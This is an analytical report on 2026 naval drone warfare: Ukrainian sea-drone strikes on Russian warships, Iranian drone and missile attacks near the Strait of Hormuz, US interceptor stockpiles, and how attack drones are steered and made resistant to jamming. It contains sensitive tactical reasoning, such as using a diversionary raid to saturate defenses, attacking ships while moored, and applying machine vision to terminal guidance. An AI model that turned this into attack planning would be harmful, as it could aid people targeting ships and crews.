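President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that a Ka-27 helicopter was destroyed with the ship. The only evidence for this is Ukraine's claim, but a helicopter on board would be very unlikely to have survived, because the flight deck is at the stern, which burned and then went underwater.

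Reports of casualties conflict. Eastern Libyan authorities said there were none, according to Al-Monitor's *Ukraine claims it sank Russian warship off Libya* (2026). *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port* (Höller, 2026) cites a Reuters report of ten injured, including Russians and Libyans, and an Al Jazeera report of one death. The claim of no casualties is hard to believe because the ship burned and rolled over. Russia's Defense Ministry did not immediately comment.

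Hours later, drone boats attacked a Russian cargo ship off Benghazi. Early reports called it the *Ascalon*, but the SBU identified it as the *Angara*, a sanctioned ship that it says carries Russian weapons to Syria and Libya. Video shows a boat ramming a cargo ship and exploding. *Ukrainian drones sink Russian warship in North Africa* (Stockwell, Harvey and Lendon, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that it disabled the *Angara*. A satellite image later showed the ship blackened but afloat near the corvette's pier.

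### How many boats got through

Zelenskyy said that Ukraine used seven boats against the two ships. CBS News' *Russian warship struck by suspected Ukrainian sea drones at Benghazi naval base* (2026) reports different numbers from two officers of the Libyan National Army, which controls eastern Libya. They said that the defenders destroyed at least four boats and that two hit the corvette.

The officers were apparently describing only the attack on the *Merkury*. Six boats there and one at the *Angara* would make seven, which would explain the different counts.

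Accounts differ on how many boats the defenders stopped. The SBU says the boats came through dense fire and reached their targets, according to 24 Kanal's *Як Україна знищила російський військовий корвет "Меркурій"* (2026). But at least one probably did not, because local people photographed a disabled boat. Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, considers the picture credible.

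However, the video that Ukraine released shows several boats hitting the side of the moored ship, and residents told Al Jazeera that they saw three attack it. If at least three hit, the Libyan count of two is too low. But Ukraine chose the footage, and showing one explosion from two cameras can make it look like two. The satellite images show only the result, so they can't confirm how many boats hit the ship.

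Sutton identifies the disabled boat as a Sea Baby-II, also known as the Sargan-3000. There is no reliable public price for this type, so the sums below use $250,000, the top of the range for the original Sea Baby:

| Account | Boats sent | Boats that hit | Share that hit | Cost of boats | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan officers, *Merkury* only | at least 6 | 2 | at most 33% | at least $1.5 million | at least $750,000 |
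| Libyan count plus one boat at the *Angara* | 7 | 3 | 43% | $1.75 million | $583,000 |
| Ukrainian account, less the disabled boat | 7 | 6 | 86% | $1.75 million | $292,000 |
| Ukrainian account as given | 7 | 7 | 100% | $1.75 million | $250,000 |

The raid cost Ukraine about the same whoever is right, because Ukraine loses each boat whether or not the boat hits. With seven boats, Ukraine destroyed about $114 worth of corvette for each dollar spent on the boats, compared with $40–47 for the *Ivanovets* and the *Tsezar Kunikov*. If the Sea Baby-II costs twice as much as the older boat, the figure falls to $57.

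The boats were probably a small part of the operation's cost. Ukrainian operatives watched Russian ships in the Mediterranean for months beforehand, and Ukraine had to get the boats there. If the whole operation cost $20 million, which is only a guess, the corvette was still worth nine times as much.

The Libyan numbers matter more for defenders because, if they are right, the defense stopped two-thirds of the boats sent at the *Merkury* and still lost the ship. Two hits could well have been enough. A late-model Sea Baby can carry up to 1,000 kilograms of explosive, so two would deliver about twice as much as the three Maguras that first hit the *Ivanovets*. But the Sea Baby-II may carry a different charge, and the corvette's own ammunition may also have exploded.

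### Who shot at the boats, and where they came from

A Ukrainian commando who took part told the Wall Street Journal that a helicopter and machine guns on motorboats had fired at the sea drones, according to Focus's *Семь морских дронов и месяцы подготовки* (2026). The SBU also describes resistance from air, water and land. Other video appears to show Libyan National Army troops shooting at a boat.

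None of these accounts mentions the *Merkury* itself firing. The crew may have fired without anyone reporting it, or may not have noticed the attack in time. There is no good public evidence about how alert they were or whether anyone had warned them.

Some of the shooting may also have been part of the second attack. Militarnyi's *Unknown Naval Drones Attack Cargo Ship in Libyan Waters* (2026) reports that Libyan aircraft went out to intercept a group of boats and that a helicopter chased one of them. By then a corvette had just sunk in the harbor, so the defenders almost certainly knew about the danger, but at least one boat still got through.

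The Libyan officers said the boats came from a base run by Ukrainian forces in western Libya. The SBU says it launched them from a mothership at sea, and the commando's account agrees. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, think a mothership is more likely than not but point out that Ukraine would have good reason to mislead people about this. If the government in Tripoli was hosting Ukrainian drone crews, it would also benefit from the claim that the boats came from a ship.

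Both could be partly true, since the operatives might live in western Libya and launch from a ship. Launching from either the western Libyan coast or a ship was feasible. Tripoli is roughly 650 kilometers from Benghazi, and the original Sea Baby can travel 1,000 kilometers with extra fuel. At 40 kilometers per hour, the trip would take about 16 hours, and a patrol might find the boats in that time. A mothership could release them much closer.

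Benghazi is almost 2,000 kilometers from Ukraine, beyond the range of these boats. The raid was therefore new mainly in how Ukraine delivered them. If any merchant ship can carry a few within reach of a port, a navy can't judge the danger there by the port's distance from the enemy's coast.

### What a moored ship can show

The attack is weak evidence of how the *Merkury* would have done at sea, because a moored ship can't turn away or speed up, and the attacker knows where it is. In the Black Sea sinkings, an early hit had to stop or slow the ship before the other boats could sink it, but the boats in Benghazi didn't need to do this.

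Crews are also less ready in port. They commonly switch off their ships' main radars, and many of them may be asleep, ashore or busy with fuel and stores. Breakwaters can hide an approaching boat. The original Sea Baby covers a kilometer in about 40 seconds at top speed. Gunners who see a boat may hesitate to fire because there are people and fuel tanks in the port behind it.

A port should also help the defender, because attackers have to come through a known entrance that booms can block, as at Sevastopol, and guns ashore can cover. But the *Merkury* was stopping at Benghazi on its way home, and it depended largely on Libyan forces for whatever protection the harbor had.

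Sinking a moored ship doesn't require much autonomy, or even a drone. In October 2000, al-Qaeda suicide bombers in a small boat blew a hole in the destroyer USS *Cole* as it refueled in Aden, killing 17 sailors, though the ship survived. Drone boats let attackers carry out the same kind of attack with several charges and without losing any of their own people.

This weakness matters because no warship can avoid port for long. US destroyers in the Red Sea had to leave to reload their missile cells, and a destroyer that can stop almost any attack at sea may be much easier to hit while it reloads. The attack on the *Merkury* is better evidence that navies should guard ports of call than that they should keep modern warships away from hostile coasts. The *Ivanovets*, the *Kunikov* and the *Kotov* are more relevant to the second claim because they were all at sea when they were attacked.

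### Two missile corvettes in the north

The *Grad* and the *Naro-Fominsk* are small Buyan-M-class ships that carry Kalibr and Oniks cruise missiles. With the Turkish straits closed, they are among the few warships Russia can still send to the Black Sea. The Maritime Executive's *Huge Drone Raid on Ust-Luga Covered an Attack on Russian Corvette* (2026) explains that they are small enough to travel from the Baltic by river and canal, past Moscow. Destroying one in the north could keep its missiles from reaching the Black Sea.

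The *Grad* was making this journey in early October 2025 when Ukraine attacked it in the southern half of Lake Onega, northeast of St. Petersburg. Neither the weapon nor any damage has been confirmed. The attack shows that Ukraine could find a warship deep inside Russia. This may be easier on an inland waterway, where a ship has only one route and must wait at locks.

Ukrainian aerial drones hit the *Naro-Fominsk* in the early hours of November 11, 2026, near the Russian island of Gogland, about 180 kilometers west of St. Petersburg. A Russian Telegram channel reported the attack first, followed by the SBU, according to The Insider's *Russian missile ship damaged in Ukrainian drone attack in Gulf of Finland* (2026). Neither source named the type of drone.

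The best evidence of the damage is a briefing by the Estonian colonel Aron Kalmus, reported in ERR's *Officer* (2026). Estonia supports Ukraine, but it watches this stretch of sea closely and didn't take part in the attack. Kalmus said that several drones had hit the ship and that there were dead and wounded on board. He declined to give the number of hits to avoid revealing what Estonian intelligence could see.

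The Telegram channel reported the ship had left under its own power. According to Texty's *Як українські дрони уразили ракетний корабель РФ* (2026), Kalmus said it started toward St. Petersburg but then stopped and needed another ship's help. The two accounts are consistent if the channel was describing only the first part of the trip. Neither establishes whether the missile launchers still worked, so it is too early to count the ship as destroyed.

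The *Naro-Fominsk*, a Buyan-M, displaces about half as much as the *Merkury*, yet it stayed afloat after several hits, while the *Merkury* capsized after perhaps two or three. This is most likely because aerial drones carry much smaller charges and usually hit above the waterline. Unless the *Naro-Fominsk* was at anchor, the several hits also suggest that an operator or an automated system corrected the drones' course late in the flight.

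### The raid on Ust-Luga as cover

On the same night, Ukraine attacked Ust-Luga, a major Russian oil port less than 100 kilometers from Gogland, with many drones. The drones damaged storage tanks, pumping stations and pipelines, and Kalmus estimates that they cut the port's daily capacity by more than half.

Ukraine's General Staff called the attack on the ship a separate operation, while the SBU described it as part of the wider one. According to The Maritime Executive, the attack clearly exploited the fact that Russian air defenses were busy elsewhere. A raid can provide this cover by using up interceptors, drawing helicopters toward the port and filling radar screens with contacts, so that a few drones heading out to sea may look like strays. The ship then has to rely on its own weapons, and Buyan-Ms have weak defenses against drones.

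Suppose ten drones fly toward a ship. On a night with no other raid, defenses ashore and in the air stop 70% of them, and the ship's guns stop 30% of the rest, so about two hit. If a raid elsewhere reduces the share stopped ashore and in the air to 20%, between five and six hit. The attacker has sent no more drones at the ship, and the drones in the other raid do useful damage of their own.

The raid strained the defenders. Kalmus said Russian air defenses shot down at least one Russian helicopter that was helping fight off the drones. Ukraine had used a similar method at Sevastopol in 2022, and the Russians fired on their own side there too.

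It is still uncertain how much the cover helped. Russia has not disclosed which defenses, if any, were protecting the *Naro-Fominsk* that night, and the ship's own defenses were so weak that it might have taken several hits even if Ust-Luga had been quiet. A destroyer with its own long-range radar and missiles would lose much less protection if the defenses ashore were busy, though it would still be more vulnerable if the raid drew away its fighter cover.

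## Iranian drones and the US Navy around the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and bombed it for 39 days before a ceasefire in April. In the first four days Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, but within a week its drone launches had fallen by 83% and its missile launches by 90%. In May, despite the ceasefire, US destroyers came under fire in the Strait of Hormuz, and in July the United States resumed its operations and its blockade of Iranian ports. By November President Trump was considering a return to full-scale war.

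Iran fired 2,000 drones in four days, an average of 500 a day. That daily average is more than the total number of Houthi weapons the Navy reported engaging in 15 months in the Red Sea. If a destroyer has 40 interceptors and fires two at each target, 500 drones would use up the interceptors of 25 destroyers. But Iran fired mainly at the Gulf states, while the Navy's ships stayed in the Arabian Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. Park notes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that no warship able to fire SM-3s or SM-6s operated inside the Persian Gulf before the ceasefire.

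Many of these ships were probably still within range of a Shahed, which can fly 1,000 kilometers or more. Distance protected them mainly by making them hard to find and giving them hours to move before a drone could arrive. The war's heaviest drone attacks are therefore poor evidence of whether a destroyer could survive one.

### Destroyers in the strait

On May 4 the destroyers USS *Truxtun* and USS *Mason* sailed through the strait into the Gulf. Iran launched missiles and drones at them and sent small boats to interfere, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of "Project Freedom"* (2026). Other air defenses in the area helped protect the destroyers.

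Three days later both ships came back out with a third destroyer, USS *Rafael Peralta*. CENTCOM (2026) reported another attack with "multiple missiles, drones and small boats", none of which hit. US forces then bombed the launch sites.

These appear to be the best-documented drone attacks on US warships in the war, but CENTCOM gave the number of drones only as "multiple" and did not say whether missiles, guns, aircraft or jamming stopped them. That is too little information to calculate an exchange ratio.

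The strait should have favored the attacker. A Shahed launched from 30 kilometers away reaches a ship in ten minutes, and a cruise missile takes less than two. A destroyer moving at 30 knots travels only 9 kilometers in ten minutes, so an operator steering the drone would have little sea to search.

In June, Iran launched drones at merchant ships. US forces shot down two early in the month (The Jerusalem Post, *US shoots down two Iranian drones threatening int'l shipping*) and several more on June 12. CENTCOM said it had "downed all of them" (The News International, *US military intercepts Iran attack drones over Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

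The attacks on warships that CENTCOM reported in September involved ballistic missiles, which are faster than drones. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missiles and many of its boats, fired them at a Navy warship twice in two days. The United States responded on September 8 by destroying five tankers, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026). The IRGC also claimed to have hit two destroyers, which CENTCOM denied, according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026). No drone or other weapon has been publicly confirmed to have hit a US warship in this war.

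Iran had trouble finding targets after US strikes damaged its coastal surveillance posts. *U.S. Forces Destroy Iranian-Linked Dhow Accused of Targeting Navy Ships* (Schuler, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the IRGC was putting unarmed spotters on small boats to pick out merchant ships. On October 6, after taking off the crew, US forces destroyed a dhow, a traditional cargo boat, that they accused of helping to target Navy ships in the Gulf of Oman.

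Merchant ships fared much worse than the destroyers. Two cargo ships, the *GFS Pride* and the *Cape Dao*, sank near the strait in October after separate attacks. Schuler's report describes the weapons only as projectiles, so these losses can't be attributed to drones.

### The attack on a contracted vessel

On September 14 Iran hit a ship under contract to the United States. Two Fox News sources said Iran used four drones and at least one missile, according to Schuler's *Fox News: Iran Attack Hits U.S.-Contracted Ship* (2026). One weapon struck the ship and caused minor injuries, including smoke inhalation. Two days later, neither government had made a statement, according to Anadolu's *US-contracted vessel struck in Iranian attack near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

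US officials later told NBC News that the weapon that hit the ship was a cruise missile. They would not name the ship but said it was not a Navy vessel. Eight Marines on board inhaled smoke, and some had possible symptoms of brain injury, such as concussion and headaches. The Maritime Executive's *Eight U.S. Marines Were Injured in Iranian Strike on a Ship* reports that all eight have returned to duty.

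The two accounts are consistent. If both are right, none of the four drones hit, and the missile did all the damage. This is plausible because a basic Shahed can't follow a moving ship. It is not known whether the drones missed or were shot down, whether they helped by distracting the defenders, or whether the ship had any defenses of its own.

*38 sailors, Marines wounded this month in Middle East* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a Pentagon database listed 29 sailors and nine Marines wounded in action in all of September. Eight of the nine Marines were probably those wounded on the contracted vessel, but no public information links the 29 sailors to that ship or to drones.

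The wounding of 29 sailors does not confirm Iran's claim about the two destroyers either. The sailors may have been ashore or on other vessels, and serious damage to a destroyer would be hard to hide for long. Still, that is a large number of injuries for the Pentagon to leave unexplained.

### Which weapons the United States ran short of

CSIS found that, except in rare cases, US forces saved their best interceptors, including SM-6s and land-based Patriots, for targets other than drones. The United States and the Gulf states instead shot drones down from helicopters and planes, with guns and air-to-air missiles.

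An air-to-air missile costs much less than the two SM-2s that a destroyer in the Red Sea might have fired at each drone. Two SM-2s cost about 145 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. One AIM-120, at $1.03 million, costs about 29 times as much as the drone, and one Sidewinder, at $447,000, about 13 times as much. These ratios assume that every air-to-air missile hits, and they leave out the cost of keeping aircraft in the air. CSIS considers the AIM-120 better than letting a drone through but "not a long-term solution".

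Defenders fired most of the scarce interceptors at ballistic missiles rather than drones. The table below covers the 39 days before the ceasefire. The stock and usage figures are CSIS estimates reported by Small Wars Journal, and the production rates come from CSIS, Park and the Pentagon's 2025 budget. THAAD is a land-based interceptor for ballistic missiles.

| Interceptor | Stock before the war | Used in 39 days | Left at the ceasefire | Made per year | Years of production used |
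|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM-3 | 410 | 130–250 | 160–280 | — | — |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | 190–370 | 790–970 | 125 | 1.5–3.0 |
| Patriot (PAC-3) | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 900–1,270 | 650, about half for the US | 3.3–4.4 |
| THAAD | 360 | 190–290 | 70–170 | 96 | 2.0–3.0 |

The inventories are classified, so these numbers are rough. In July CSIS put the remaining THAAD stock at 234 to 278, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). That is well above the April range. Three months of production at 96 a year would have added only about 24, so CSIS must have revised its estimate.

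Figures for Standard Missile use also differ. Park cites a CNN report that actual use was near the low estimates, which would be 130 SM-3s and 190 SM-6s, or 20% of the combined stock. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* puts use at about a third of the stock, but its figure also includes SM-2s.

Even at the low estimates, the Navy fired 320 SM-3s and SM-6s against Iran, or about eight a day. That was roughly 17 times its rate in the Red Sea, where it had fired about one missile of any type every two days. Including SM-2s in the Iran figures would make the difference larger. At Small Wars Journal's prices of $28.7 million for an SM-3 and $5.3 million for an SM-6, the 320 missiles cost $4.7 billion, about seven times as much as the missiles that ships fired against the Houthis.

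If the Navy kept firing at the same pace, its remaining SM-3s would last 84 days at the low estimate of use and 25 at the high one. Its SM-6s would last between 83 and 199 days. These stocks are enough for another round of fighting with Iran but could be far too small for a war with China.

### How long replacement takes

Dividing the number of missiles used by yearly production understates how long it will take to replace them. According to Park, the first SM-3s and SM-6s in the 2027 budget will arrive 36 to 39 months after Congress provides the money. If the money had been available when that budget year began on October 1, 2026, the first missiles would have arrived between October 2029 and January 2030.

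Missiles ordered earlier will arrive sooner. Mark Cancian of CSIS told the BBC, as quoted by Army Times, that "what we're getting now are missiles that were funded in 2023". Park expects these earlier orders to bring both stocks back to prewar levels in early 2029, almost three years after the ceasefire. For the SM-6, that means a net gain of only about 70 to 135 missiles a year. Any Standard Missiles fired after April would delay the recovery.

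RTX, which makes the SM-6, plans to raise production to more than 500 a year. At that rate, it would need five to nine months to replace the 190 to 370 missiles used, but it first has to expand the factory and find the parts. The Navy has asked for 540 SM-6s in 2027. CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration* (2026) reported in July that industry could not replace munitions as quickly as US forces were using them.

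CSIS's November update was no more encouraging. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) describes a few stocks as critically short, and J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) reports that the update found missile-defense interceptors in the worst shape.

The shortage of land-based interceptors could also put ships in more danger. The Standard Missiles on destroyers are the main alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, but CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* notes that the ships are generally too far away to help. If the land-based interceptors ran out, commanders might have to move destroyers closer to Iran, where drones and small boats could reach them more easily.

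### A drone boat that lays mines

*US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that a US warplane destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat in the strait with a direct hit on November 29. CENTCOM released video of the strike and said the boat was trying to lay mines. That claim rests on CENTCOM's word, but it is plausible because the IRGC had been announcing explosions on routes it had forbidden ships to use and blaming them on mines.

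Iran has worked on uncrewed boats since at least 2012, when researchers at a Tehran university showed a prototype that could carry 4 kilograms. But until this strike, some of the best evidence of how such boats might perform in combat came from the Houthis, according to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026).

A drone boat that rams a ship has to find it, catch it and survive gunfire on the way in. It threatens one ship at a time, and the danger ends if the defenders destroy it. A drone boat that lays mines only has to reach a set position, without steering toward a moving target, and it can return for another load. Ukraine damaged several Russian ships in 2023 with mines laid this way.

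Destroying the boat helps only if it has not yet dropped its mines. Once the mines are in the water, the defender has to search the whole lane, however few there are. Suppose the lane is 3 kilometers wide and 60 kilometers long, and an underwater drone moving at 3 knots scans a strip 200 meters wide. One drone would need about 160 hours, or nearly a week, to cover the lane once. Another boat could then lay more mines overnight, and the search would have to start again.

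Shipowners pay more for insurance while the defenders search for suspected mines. Suppose the added premium is 0.5% of a ship's value per voyage, and 20 ships worth $50 million each pass every day. That adds up to $5 million a day, or $35 million for a week's search. If the boat and its mines cost $250,000, the extra insurance costs 140 times as much as the attack, even if no ship hits a mine. Shipowners would pay the same extra premiums if the boat had been empty but the defenders couldn't be sure.

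With $35 million at stake, a $1 million weapon is worth using on the boat if it raises the chance of stopping the minelaying by 3 percentage points. The larger cost is keeping aircraft and sensors over the strait constantly to catch boats before they drop anything. Michael Connell, an Iran specialist at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Newsweek that drones raise the risk to US forces and shipping "while at the same time tying down resources".

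Iran could also lay mines from fishing boats with a few men aboard, but with a drone boat it loses no crew when a US aircraft finds the boat. This matters more now that the United States has destroyed much of Iran's regular navy.

### American drones in the strait

The Navy has sent its own drones to hunt the mines. An underwater drone scans the seabed with sonar, so the Navy doesn't have to send a crewed ship into a possible minefield. Losing a drone is much less serious than losing a minesweeper.

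Drones working alone are easy to capture. In September the IRGC captured a Dive-LD, a large underwater drone made by the American company Anduril. CENTCOM said the drone was an outdated model, disabled and adrift, according to The Maritime Executive. On September 27 Iran released images that appeared to show it had captured a second drone, a smaller Remus 600, which the Navy uses to gather intelligence.

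Eric Lob, who studies Iran at Florida International University, told Newsweek that Iran had copied captured aerial drones before. Iran may learn less from an old submersible than it hopes, but it could find out how the Navy searches for mines and which ones the Navy is likely to miss.

Surveillance boats have the same weakness. The Navy has operated small uncrewed boats with cameras and radar in the region since 2021, mainly to watch more water than its crewed ships can cover. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took one in tow, and the Navy had to send a crewed patrol ship and a helicopter before the Iranians let it go.

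An uncrewed boat also helped rescue the two crew members of an Apache helicopter that went down near the strait. A crewed rescue would have put more people within reach of Iranian weapons, so the boat was useful for a reason that had little to do with its price.

The United States also attacked with drones. In July it used drone boats in combat for the first time, attacking a facility where Iran maintains submarines and ships, according to CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* (2026). Damaging such a facility could protect US ships by keeping Iranian vessels in port. US forces also fired LUCAS drones, $35,000 copies of the Shahed with a range of about 500 miles and a 40-pound warhead, but CSIS found that the US had too few of them to match Iran's salvos.

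The Navy's underwater drones and surveillance boats made it safer to look for mines and let the Navy watch more of the water, but none of them can shoot down a Shahed or a cruise missile. By late September tankers were carrying more than 10 million barrels of crude a day through the strait, apparently without direct Navy escorts. CENTCOM would not explain in detail how it had managed this, so it is hard to know how much the drones contributed.

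## Who or what steers the drone in the last kilometers

In the best-documented drone attacks on warships, people steered the drones by video, though writers often call these drones autonomous. *The Role of Autonomous Drones in the Black Sea Naval War* (Popa, Learschi and Crăciun, 2026) calls Ukraine's Magura and Sea Baby boats autonomous while also describing their cameras and satellite links. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

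Whether an operator or software is steering the boat affects which of a ship's defenses work. Jamming the radio link can stop a boat that needs an operator, but it has no effect on one whose software has already taken over terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the approach.

### Four ways to steer

The simplest drones follow a fixed course to coordinates entered before launch. They need accurate coordinates and a way to determine their own position, usually satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. This method can work against a building, but a destroyer at 30 knots moves its own length in about ten seconds, so a drone sent to where the ship was a minute earlier would miss.

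With remote steering, a person watches live video and corrects the drone's path until it hits. This requires a practiced operator and a link that can carry video. It fails when the link drops or the operator misjudges the approach. Delay is also a problem. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds on small drones over land, which matter little against a building, but a destroyer at 30 knots moves 30 to 45 meters in that time.

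With a target lock, the operator selects the target on the screen, and software then steers the drone using machine vision, following the target in the camera's images. The drone no longer needs the link to the operator, but it has to keep the target in view. A drone that loses sight of a building can fly straight on and probably still hit it, but a ship may have turned away after half a minute out of view.

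With automatic target selection, the software searches an area, selects a target and attacks it without a person choosing that particular target. The main danger is that it selects the wrong one. The software can check a building against a stored picture of the place, but a ship is harder to identify because it could be anywhere in a large area, among other ships that look much like it.

Weapons that select their own targets have long been used at sea. Anti-ship cruise missiles do it with radar, and naval mines don't need a person to choose the ship. A cheap drone that can do it with a camera would be new.

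### How Ukraine's operators steered their boats

The boats that sank the *Ivanovets* combined an autopilot with human operators. Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina, in *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis*, interviewed one of the pilots. He said that the boats can follow a programmed route across the Black Sea while a pilot watches, and that pilots often steer the final run by hand over Starlink. He compared it to a jeweler's work, because such a small boat is hard to control in a choppy sea. (He also counted ten boats and six hits, more than the six boats and three or four hits in the Snake Island Institute's account.)

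In the attack on the *Tsezar Kunikov* two weeks later, the operators were at desks in Kyiv, hundreds of kilometers away, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024). An operator has two computers and a control panel, and may sit there for a day or two. The convoy they were hunting began to move a few hours before the boats arrived, so the operators redirected the boats to the *Kunikov*. Boats on a fixed course would have missed the convoy.

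*Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum report, instead reports that three to five Maguras can surround a ship autonomously and that a person only has to detonate them. The designers may have tried this, but it is hard to reconcile with what the pilots describe. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals footage of uncrewed surface vessels deployed in Black Sea* (2025) describes a control station with an aircraft-style yoke and a throttle lever, which boats that steered themselves would probably not need.

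The evidence for the other cases is weaker. In the table below, "documented" means that the people involved have described the steering and that video or equipment supports their account. "Claimed" means that the only evidence is the word of the maker or user, and "inferred" means that the steering is deduced from the circumstances.

| Attack or weapon | Steering at the end | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
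| *Ivanovets*, 2024 | Remote steering | Documented |
| *Tsezar Kunikov*, 2024 | Remote steering | Documented |
| *Sergey Kotov*, 2024 | Remote steering | Inferred from the unit and type of boat |
| Submarine at Novorossiysk, 2025 | Programmed route, perhaps then its own guidance | Inferred |
| New Sea Baby boats, 2025 | Software that helps tell friend from foe | Claimed by the SBU |
| *Naro-Fominsk*, 2026 | Late corrections by an operator or software | Inferred from several hits |
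| *Merkury*, 2026 | Probably remote steering | Inferred from onboard video |
| Houthi drone boats | Pilot aboard until the attack run, then unclear | Inferred |
| Iranian drones sent at US destroyers, 2026 | Unknown | None |

In its statement on the *Merkury*, as quoted by Altman and Rogoway, the SBU said the boats "located the targets, and struck them". People could describe either autonomous or remotely steered boats this way. Video from the boats suggests that at least some of them had a working link during the attack, so an operator could have steered them in. The *Merkury* was also moored with no barriers around it, which would have made the final run easy for a person or software.

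But video probably makes remote steering look more common than it is. Ukraine generally receives its footage over the same kind of link that the operator needs to steer. If a boat lost its link and then hit the ship on its own, there would be no video unless another drone filmed the hit. Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly warns that weapons working without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. Software could therefore have guided some of the unexplained hits of 2026.

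The underwater attack at Novorossiysk is the best candidate for an autonomous attack. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an operator could not have steered a submerged drone over the usual video link. Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with ‘Sub Sea Baby’ drone* suggests that the drone probably followed a programmed route before its own systems took over. Euromaidan Press presents much the same account as fact, but Defense-Aerospace's *Ukrainian Underwater Drone Allegedly Damages Russian Kilo Class Submarine* notes that the SBU did not disclose the control method.

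To reach the submarine, the drone had to pass through the harbor entrance and then turn back sharply. Sutton called this "extremely challenging navigation", according to NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine*. But the submarine was at its berth, so a fixed course could have been enough. This attack probably relied on autonomy more than the others did, but its result is among the most doubtful because it is still unclear whether the explosion damaged the submarine.

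### Why jamming pushes designers toward machine vision

Ukraine's first drone boat mission lost its Starlink connection in September 2022 because sanctions kept the service from working in Crimea, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The connection was essential because, as the analyst Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), the antennas let operators guide the boats and classify targets from the video.

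In the May 2023 attack on the *Ivan Khurs*, operators lost their connection to the drone boats roughly 100 meters from the ship, a Ukrainian general known as "Borets" told Ukrainska Pravda. The operators could neither see nor steer, and the Russian crew began to fight the boats off. After the connection returned, the boats chased the ship for hours under fire, and some ran out of fuel.

A Magura at full speed covers 100 meters in about five seconds. A working target lock would have had to steer the boats for only those few seconds, but they apparently had none, or it failed.

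Ukraine first responded with better links. Newer Maguras have a backup for almost every communication and control channel. Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit studies the jamming at each target and equips the boats to deal with it. Some boats now carry their own electronic warfare equipment. Sutton shows one of them, a Sea Baby-II that washed up in Romania.

These measures don't always work. In June 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța, and Ukraine's navy said it had lost control of the drone because of Russian electronic warfare. Russia seems to depend on the same kind of link. That month Ukraine destroyed three Russian drone boats fitted with Starlink terminals, according to a Ukrainian defense ministry adviser cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*. If the adviser is right, the American company that operates Starlink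 could in principle have disconnected the boats.

Machine vision removes the need for a link once the software has locked onto the target. How much this helps depends on where the jamming starts. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200–300 meters on land. A Magura crosses 300 meters in 14 seconds, which gives a large ship little time to get out of the way if the boat is already on course to hit it. A boat that loses its link 3 kilometers out needs well over two minutes to arrive. In that time a ship at 20 knots travels more than a kilometer and can turn around completely, so the boat needs software that can follow it.

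Fiber-optic cable is another way to avoid jamming. A small aerial drone unwinds the cable as it flies, and the cable carries the operator's signals in place of radio. UNITED24 Media describes Ukrainian sea drones that carry and launch these aerial drones. The operator steers the aerial drone until impact, but the sea drone still needs its own link to an operator, and the aerial drones carry far too little explosive to sink a corvette.

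### What the sea does to machine vision

There is little public evidence on machine vision in attacks at sea, so most of what follows is inferred from its use on land. In some ways a ship should be easier to follow than a tank, because it is much larger and open water has no trees or buildings to hide it. A destroyer at 30 knots moves at 56 kilometers per hour, which is slower than the vehicles that two Ukrainian systems described by CSIS can follow, according to their makers (64 and 80 kilometers per hour).

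Glare could be a serious problem for targeting software at sea. According to CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, such software has mistaken the glint from puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its targets. When the sun is low, much of the sea glints the same way. Waves and spray are worse for a drone boat than for an aircraft, because the boat's camera is so close to the water. In a rough sea, the target ship may keep vanishing from view while the picture rolls and pitches.

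Smoke is likely to be a problem mainly for the boats that arrive after the first hit, because a burning ship looks different from the one the software locked onto and smoke may hide part of it. Ukraine's tactic of steering later boats into the first hole also requires precision. CSIS found that a target lock could get a drone to a tank but could not guarantee a hit on a weak spot. A target lock that only ensured a hit somewhere on the ship would be less useful to Group 13 than a good pilot.

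Decoys and camouflage, such as the dark paint on the bows and sterns of some Russian ships, can fool both people and software. CSIS reports that AI can recognize some decoys that people miss, but engineers have to keep retraining it on new images. Retraining is easier for tanks, which Ukrainian drones film constantly, than for corvettes.

Civilian ships may be the biggest obstacle to automatic target selection. The *Sergey Kotov* tried to escape by maneuvering among them. Suppose the software recognizes a warship 95% of the time and mistakes a merchant ship for one 2% of the time. In an area with one warship and 50 merchant ships, it would on average mistake one merchant ship for a warship, so about half of its targets would be wrong. With a target lock, a person has already chosen the ship, and the software only has to avoid switching to another.

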